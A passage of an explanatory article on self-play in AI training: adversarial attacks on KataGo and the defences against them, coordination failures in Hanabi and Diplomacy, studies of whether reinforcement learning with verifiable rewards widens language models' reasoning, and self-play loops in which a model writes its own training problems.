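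People don't play like this, and strategies that lose on purpose are weak, so the proof doesn't cover the strongest play. To study that, the researchers sampled about 1,000 players per game by varying the depth and random choices of search programs, and included some that tried to lose. They then found a mixture of players that none of the others could beat, removed the players in it, and repeated this with the rest. These groups were largest at middling strength and smaller near the top. But the Go games in this experiment used a 3 × 3 board, and even there the strongest group contained more than one style.

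In a simple learning experiment, the researchers kept a population of players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all the real games. This suggests that a program that starts out weak needs varied opponents, while one that already plays well, thanks to search or human examples, may only need to play against itself.

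DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, trained against a league of opponents that included programs designed to exploit its weaknesses. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that in that league's results, the number of circular relations correlated strongly with players' strength, unlike in Hex. The top may therefore have a different shape in StarCraft, although players produced by training may not be typical of the game.

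### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-known evidence against a narrow top comes from Go. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It had learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and had trained for more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly. They first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Later they also let KataGo search more.

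The first adversary used 0.13 percent as much training computation as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

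The researchers repeated the attack on the corrected KataGo and found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

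Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The table gives the adversary's results when it ran 600 visits (search simulations) per move.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Corrected | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 41 of 50 |
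| Original | 10 million | 36 of 50 |

More search helps KataGo against the attack, but it isn't a practical defence. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

Despite these results, the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go players. The experiments behind the spinning top were unlikely to find it because their sample had no players trained to exploit a particular opponent. Such cycles may be rare among strong players who are trying to play well, which would explain why self-play makes steady progress, even if a strange strategy can beat the strongest of them.

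Self-play did not correct the error because KataGo's opponent shared it, so neither side had a reason to attack a ring. If such a ring decided one self-play game in a million, a run of 29 million games, as long as AlphaGo Zero's longest, would contain only 29 examples. KataGo's developers had already fixed a fault that they believed was limiting the diversity of self-play games, according to an old release note quoted in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*.

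A promotion test based on games against earlier versions would miss the error too, since those versions probably share it. To find the weakness, the researchers needed a player that was not trained to play Go well in general.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against such programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the method to beat several programs.

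### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have tried to correct its misjudgments by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the attack is already under way. The share was 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new network using 32 visits per move. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

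Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others, iterated adversarial training, ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the other defence, the researchers built a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so KataGo might judge a group's safety by local clues that fail for a large ring. A vision transformer can directly relate points anywhere on the board.

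| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
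| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. Tseng and colleagues find this mistake strange, because KataGo trained under that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

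The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary. The separately trained adversary that won 81 percent of games after the arms race won only 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, though it took less than 5 percent as much computation to train as its opponent. By the end of the arms race, KataGo could beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, but it still lost to new ones that used much the same method.

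Human players who have learned to deal with one ring can deal with the others, because the variations make little difference to the best reply. The defended networks seem to have learned particular rings instead of the general idea. Each version of KataGo in the arms race could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the lineage kept what it learned, but that knowledge was narrow in the same way as Samuel's tape of saved positions.

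Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. But finding those attacks takes a lot of computation, and in their arms race the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They also suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies or approximate a Nash equilibrium directly.

### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, and named self-play as a likely remaining cause. Their transformer program is a fair test, though it is weaker than KataGo. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

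In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, alternated between convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games, and ResTNet lost 24 percent.

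Neither network had learned from self-play, so self-play can't be the only cause. Large rings are probably rare in human games too. The networks had the same training data, so the difference between them must come mainly from their design. A test on ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, supports this. The researchers found more than 1.6 million ladders in human games, so the networks had plenty of examples. The researchers trained a small add-on to each network to predict whether the chased stones would escape. It was right 59 percent of the time with the convolutional network and 80 percent with ResTNet.

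Network design and a shortage of examples probably both contribute to the ring weakness. Lineages that start from different random weights can share a weakness, as KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did, because their networks and games are similar. Testing a lineage against a separately trained one is better than testing it only against itself, but it may still miss a weakness they share.

ResTNet is a promising fix, but Ju and colleagues tested it against an existing adversary, not one trained to beat it. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones. The conference version, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), still concludes that none of its three defences can withstand attacks adapted to them.

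### Private conventions in Hanabi

KataGo's mistake is a mistake against any opponent, and a good enough opponent can prove it. In cooperative games, however, a line of models can learn behavior that is right with one partner but useless with another.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Suppose a program learns to use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card". A copy of the program reads the hint the same way, so the two score well together. But a program from another training run may have learned to read it as "discard your oldest card".

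Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that programs trained by a strong self-play method scored about 24 points when paired with themselves, but averaged only about 2.5 when paired with programs from separate runs of the same method.

The researchers explain the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program playing with its own copy can settle on any of the nine and score the full point every time. But two separately trained programs that each settled on one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one both players can pick out without agreeing beforehand.

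Their remedy, other-play, changes the training objective to

maximize the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

J is the score of two players together, π is the policy, and φ swaps labels that the rules treat alike, such as the colours in Hanabi. In training, the program plays with a copy of itself, to which red may appear as blue and blue as green. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails, so the program has to use hints that mean the same thing after the swap.

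Other-play raised the average score between separately trained programs to about 15, and to about 22 when the programs also had to predict their own hidden cards during training. In a small preliminary test with people, a program trained with both changes scored about 16 points, compared with about 9 for the ordinary self-play program. The self-play score of 24 therefore reflected both how well the program played Hanabi and how well it interpreted the moves of its own copies.

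A convention of this kind can pass the test for accumulated knowledge, since a successor can inherit it and use it immediately. But much of what the successor inherits is knowledge about its own lineage, and the only way to find out how much is to pair it with a partner from outside that lineage.

Two Hanabi partners may each have an excellent strategy and still fail together. The copies of AlphaZero that preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez did not have this problem, because chess is a two-player zero-sum game. Equilibrium strategies in such games are interchangeable, because a player using any one of them is guaranteed at least the value of the game, whichever strategy the opponent has learned.

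### Diplomacy with seven players

Competitive games with more than two players also lack that guarantee. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. An army usually needs support from another to take a defended region, so much depends on whom the other players choose to help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

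Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, one copy of DORA played against six copies of a program whose training had started from human games, and then one copy of that program played against six copies of DORA. In both tests, the lone program got only a few percent of the available score, compared with about 14 percent for an equal share.

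If DORA were simply stronger or weaker, it should have done well in one of these tests. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two programs had settled on different equilibria. Each had learned what to expect from players like itself, and six players who shared those expectations could work together in ways the seventh could not follow. The researchers suggest that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game. More self-play would make DORA better at playing with copies of itself, but the rules of Diplomacy don't determine how people cooperate, so a program has to learn that from people.

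## Does reinforcement learning add knowledge or sharpen what the model already had?

AlphaZero and DORA learned to play their games entirely through self-play, but a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It may have taught the model new mathematics or made it more reliable at methods it already had. To find out, researchers compare a trained model with its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, by having both attempt each problem many times.

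### Counting success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

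pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With two correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 49 percent, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.02. After training, it always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30.

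| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model matches it at about 60 attempts per problem and solves nearly every problem with 256. Training raised the success rate fiftyfold on 70 problems and reduced it to zero on the other 30. A pass@1 score alone would show only the improvement.

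### The evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that real models often follow this pattern. They compared base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six maths tests, and ran similar comparisons for code and for maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

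In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
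| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled one-attempt accuracy on the new competition problems but barely changed coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered coverage by 4 points.

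Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, and all of them finished within about 2 points of the base model's pass@256 on the new competition problems. Three scored slightly above the base model on those problems, and all six did on MATH500.

The researchers also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that its starting model had solved.

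A further test asked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. It used perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | the problem and the earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own solutions. This is weak evidence that the base model could have found them, both because there were only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide a single unlikely but decisive step. If the base model would write the key token of a 1,000-token solution only once in 10,000 attempts, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1 percent.

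By contrast, a Qwen model trained on R1's solutions (distillation) did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. It had apparently learned methods that the base model rarely or never used. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR stays within the limits of the base model, while distillation can extend them.

### How training loses rare solutions

STaR and ReST-EM train a model to imitate its accepted solutions, which in principle preserves their relative proportions. Reinforcement learning doesn't aim to match those proportions. Suppose one correct method appears in 30 percent of attempts at a problem and another in 1 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards the common method 30 times as often, which makes it even more common and leaves less probability for everything else.

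That does no harm on this problem, since the common method works, but it does on problems where only the rare method works. Suppose a model tries a geometric approach in 10 percent of its attempts, and that approach always solves a particular problem. If training on other problems cuts this share to 0.1 percent, the model's pass@256 on that problem falls from almost 100 percent to 23 percent.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most RLVR updates carry this risk with no chance of widening coverage. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8. At that rate, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about one part in a quadrillion. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256.

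In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight attempts per problem each time. The share of problems on which it got seven or eight attempts right rose from 16 to 64 percent. Averaged over two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

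Despite that fall in coverage, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This presumably pushed the model away from its usual mistakes and made other approaches more likely.

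Restoring randomness after training does not fully undo the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues made a trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Building long solutions from familiar steps

Sharpening can also make new problems solvable. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7 without teaching the model any new kind of step, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

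*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four artificial symbol systems, chosen so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in pretraining. In one system, each element is a group of three letters. Two elements are combined by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations, then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations, although training had included no chains.

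A problem counted as out of reach if the base model failed all 128 attempts, and as solved if the trained model succeeded in at least one attempt in eight. Training moved 22.6 percent of the problems from out of reach to solved, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. The success rate on a chain of steps closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

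This is good evidence for the mechanism, in conditions that suit it. The training covered exactly the steps the chains needed, and the problem listed them in order. But in most mathematics, much of the difficulty is working out which steps to take.

The result is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings. A model with a 0.24 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME 2024, it has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. The same improvement would therefore count as a new ability when judged by 128 attempts, but as sharpening when judged by 1,024.

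### Longer training and harder problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if it runs long enough. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the gains in coverage in *ProRL* were on synthetic reasoning tasks and in less familiar areas, where the base model did badly at first. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that more training reduced coverage on mathematics.

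Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. They sorted the MATH training problems by how often a model solved them, leaving out those it never solved. Then they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on the hard problems, the easy ones and the full set. The table gives each copy's pass@128 on three maths tests.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
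|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss but barely improved on the starting model. Its 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to one problem. When the researchers continued to 2,048 steps, pass@128 kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved, but it fell overall because the model was forgetting easier ones.

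If forgetting is what narrows coverage, long training should widen coverage on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, and narrow it on school and competition maths, where it has a lot. A small experiment with handwritten digits supports this. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network on data in which some digits were rare, then used GRPO to train it mainly on those digits. Coverage rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common digits. The explanation is plausible, but a digit classifier differs greatly from a language model. A direct test would be to train the same language model for equally long on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

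Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with the hardest problems by bringing in a teacher. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds each:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how soon it succeeds.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model barely solved or failed to solve, and the model trains on them.
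3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones, usually along with enough easier ones to give it some successes to learn from.

On average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models failed 538 problems in total, and the models trained with the method solved 226 of these. The trained models still failed 350 problems in total, so they must have failed 38 that the base models had solved.

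These gains are large, but it is hard to credit them to reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on those solutions without the later GRPO. Some of the starting scores are also suspicious. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek trained on solutions from a newer version of R1, solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older model without that training, solved 53.3 percent. A tight limit on answer length may have cut off the DeepSeek model's long reasoning, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

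### What should count as new?

A base model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would work with an astronomically large number of attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed, and researchers have to choose that number.

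Even 256 failed attempts at a problem rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 1.2 percent. A model that solves a problem in 0.5 percent of attempts has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the same model takes the test twice, with no training in between, there is a 20 percent chance that it will fail this problem the first time and solve it the second. Some of the problems that models appear to gain or lose in these studies will be due to chance in this way, and testing the base model twice would show how many.

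Lucky guesses are another problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would answer 23 percent of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts, and 64 percent in 1,024. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models' answers vary more.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the 12 of 30 AIME problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning, and the curves still looked much the same. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small. The coding results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of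 tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones on coding too.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies largely agree that in ordinary runs on familiar maths, pass@1 rises quickly, mostly on problems the base model could already solve sometimes, and coverage tends to fall if training continues. Yue and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues mainly about how many attempts should count. *ProRL*'s results probably differ because of its tasks, although nobody has shown this directly.

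They do disagree about whether the base model sets a limit. Yue and colleagues infer that it does, largely from falling coverage, but coverage can also fall when a model learns to solve some new problems and loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found such gains and losses. The stronger conclusion, that RLVR adds no new reasoning, therefore goes beyond the evidence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests a better way to report results, which includes listing the problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer can.

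The word "sharpening" can also refer to quite different findings. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school maths problems. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They still call this sharpening, because probes of the network's activity detected planted arithmetic errors about equally well at every stage. But a model could learn other things without becoming better at representing arithmetic errors. The rise in pass@256 is just as inconclusive, because it amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested.

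### What the next generation starts with

Sharpening can be real progress for a line of models. If a base model needs 50 attempts to solve a problem and its successor needs one, that gain meets the test for accumulated knowledge.

The most useful test of a new ability gives the model as many attempts at a problem as the next round of training will. If that round makes eight attempts at the five-step problem, a model with a 0.24 percent success rate has only a 2 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution, so it will rarely learn from the problem. At a 17 percent success rate, the chance is 77 percent. By making the individual steps more reliable, one generation lets the next learn from the whole problem, even if the base model could have solved it in 1,000 attempts.

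The same arithmetic makes a lost approach hard to recover. When the geometric approach fell from 10 percent of attempts to 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing it in a group of eight fell from 57 percent to under 1 percent. A successor that starts from those weights will almost never try the approach, so it will rarely earn the rewards that would make it common again. AlphaZero added random noise to its searches so that it would keep trying neglected moves. Ordinary RLVR relies on the model's own sampling, which becomes less varied as training continues.

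A developer can avoid some of this loss by stopping training earlier, training more on hard problems, or passing on data instead of weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. The solutions selected for that data can still narrow the range of solutions the successor produces. A developer could also add rare correct solutions from the base model to the training data. None of these studies followed a model through enough generations to show whether such measures preserve variety in the long run.

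Even a line of models that loses nothing from one generation to the next will use up its training problems. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts at a problem that include both successes and failures, and such mixed groups are most likely when the model solves the problem about half the time. As the model improves, more of its old problems become too easy to learn from, while the hardest may still be out of reach. To keep learning, it needs new problems of the right difficulty.

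## What happens when the model also writes its own problems?

People can write new training problems only so fast, so some developers have the language model write its own. In this kind of self-play, the model acts as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. AlphaZero didn't need a proposer, because each game against an equally strong opponent led to new positions of suitable difficulty, and the rules determined who had won. Self-play with a language model needs both a proposer and a way to determine the right answer.

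### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known version of this loop. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input. A code executor then runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 14. The loop turns programs like this into three types of task:

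- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. The executor runs the program on the solver's answer, so [3, 2, 1] is also correct.
- **Induction:** the solver sees a short description and some inputs with their outputs, and writes a program that also works on inputs it hasn't seen.

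Before a problem enters training, the executor runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give a different output the second time.

The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. This seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but those usually earn nothing because all eight attempts fail. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

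(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This value is 0.13 when the solver succeeds one time in fifty, peaks at 0.65 when it succeeds about one time in four, and falls to 0.50 when it succeeds half the time.

The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the prompt for a new deduction or abduction problem included a few of the model's past problems and an instruction to write something different.

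The table compares the results with those of two models trained on curated maths problems. The scores are averages over three coding tests and six maths tests, with one answer per problem.

| Starting model | Further training | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, 8,500 curated problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
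| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ, 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The last model had the highest overall score of the 7-billion-parameter models that Zhao and colleagues compared, 1.8 points above ORZ. But it started from a version of Qwen that specializes in code, while ORZ started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored slightly lower than ORZ and about the same as SimpleRL-Zoo. On Llama 3.1 8B, it gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for SimpleRL. The model's own problems therefore seem about as useful as several thousand curated ones, which is impressive because they took no human effort, but these results don't show that they are better.

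Training the proposer helped only a little. When the researchers trained only the solver, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they removed the past problems from the proposer's prompt, it fell to 43.8. If differences this small are reliable, varied problems mattered more than training the proposer to judge difficulty.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in Absolute Zero means that people supply no training problems. Unlike AlphaZero, the loop starts from pretrained models. The researchers also chose the three task types and wrote the prompts.

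The results suggest that pretraining matters a lot. The loop added 5.7 points to a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and more than 13 to one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 to the weaker Llama model. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved by 15.2 points in maths although it practised only on Python tasks. It probably didn't learn much new mathematics from them, so the loop may have made it better at using mathematics it already knew. Tests that allow one answer per problem can't confirm this, because they don't show which problems the starting model could have solved in hundreds of attempts.

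### Making bugs and repairing them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the same idea to software repair. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment containing a real project's source code and the other software the project needs to run. In one role the model creates bugs, and in the other it repairs them. The bugs become more complex as training continues. The method needs no human-written bug descriptions or tests.

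On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real software repair tasks, the method outperformed training on human data, though the researchers call these results early. Starting from real software may explain much of the method's strength, since each project contains code and ideas that the model didn't have to invent. People therefore still supply much of the material, even though they don't write the problems.

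### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

Many subjects have nothing like a code executor. One substitute is an agreement reward, which pays the solver for giving the answer that most of its other attempts give. If k of n attempts give the same answer, each of them earns

r = k / n

Suppose the solver makes 16 attempts at a problem. Ten give the same wrong answer and six give the right one. Each wrong attempt gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each right attempt gets 6/16, or 0.375.

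GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.531, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.121. The wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. A verifier would have reversed these signs, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one it should.

If ten attempts had been right and six had shared a wrong answer, the agreement reward would have given the same advantages as a verifier. Agreement also works well when wrong answers are scattered. If six attempts had been right and the other ten had all given different wrong answers, each wrong attempt would have received 0.0625, and the right attempts would have received the highest reward.

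Rewarding agreement therefore strengthens whichever answer is already most common. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all earn 1 and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing more from the problem, even if the answer is wrong. This can happen on a fixed set of problems too, but a proposer may also write problems that have no right answer.

R-Zero, a 2025 system, trains a proposer to write questions and a solver to answer them, without an outside answer key. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero's overall performance peaks early and then declines.

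The proposer can receive as much reward for a flawed question, even one with no right answer, as for a good hard one, because both lead the solver to give different answers across attempts.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes two other weaknesses in R-Zero. Its questions became less varied, with a diversity measure falling from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The questions also kept getting longer, and they became harder mainly because of their length, without requiring deeper reasoning. R-Few, a version that uses a small amount of human data to guide the proposer, kept both variety and length stable.

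### Checking the problems as well as the answers

These failures could come from the reward or from the problems. To separate the two, Pu, Weng and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026). The proposer wrote Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicted what each program would print.

In some runs, a filter admitted a problem only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. In the others, the loop admitted anything in a readable format. The researchers also varied the rewards. The solver received a reward either for matching the executor's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer received a larger reward when the solver failed, with failure measured against either the executor's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

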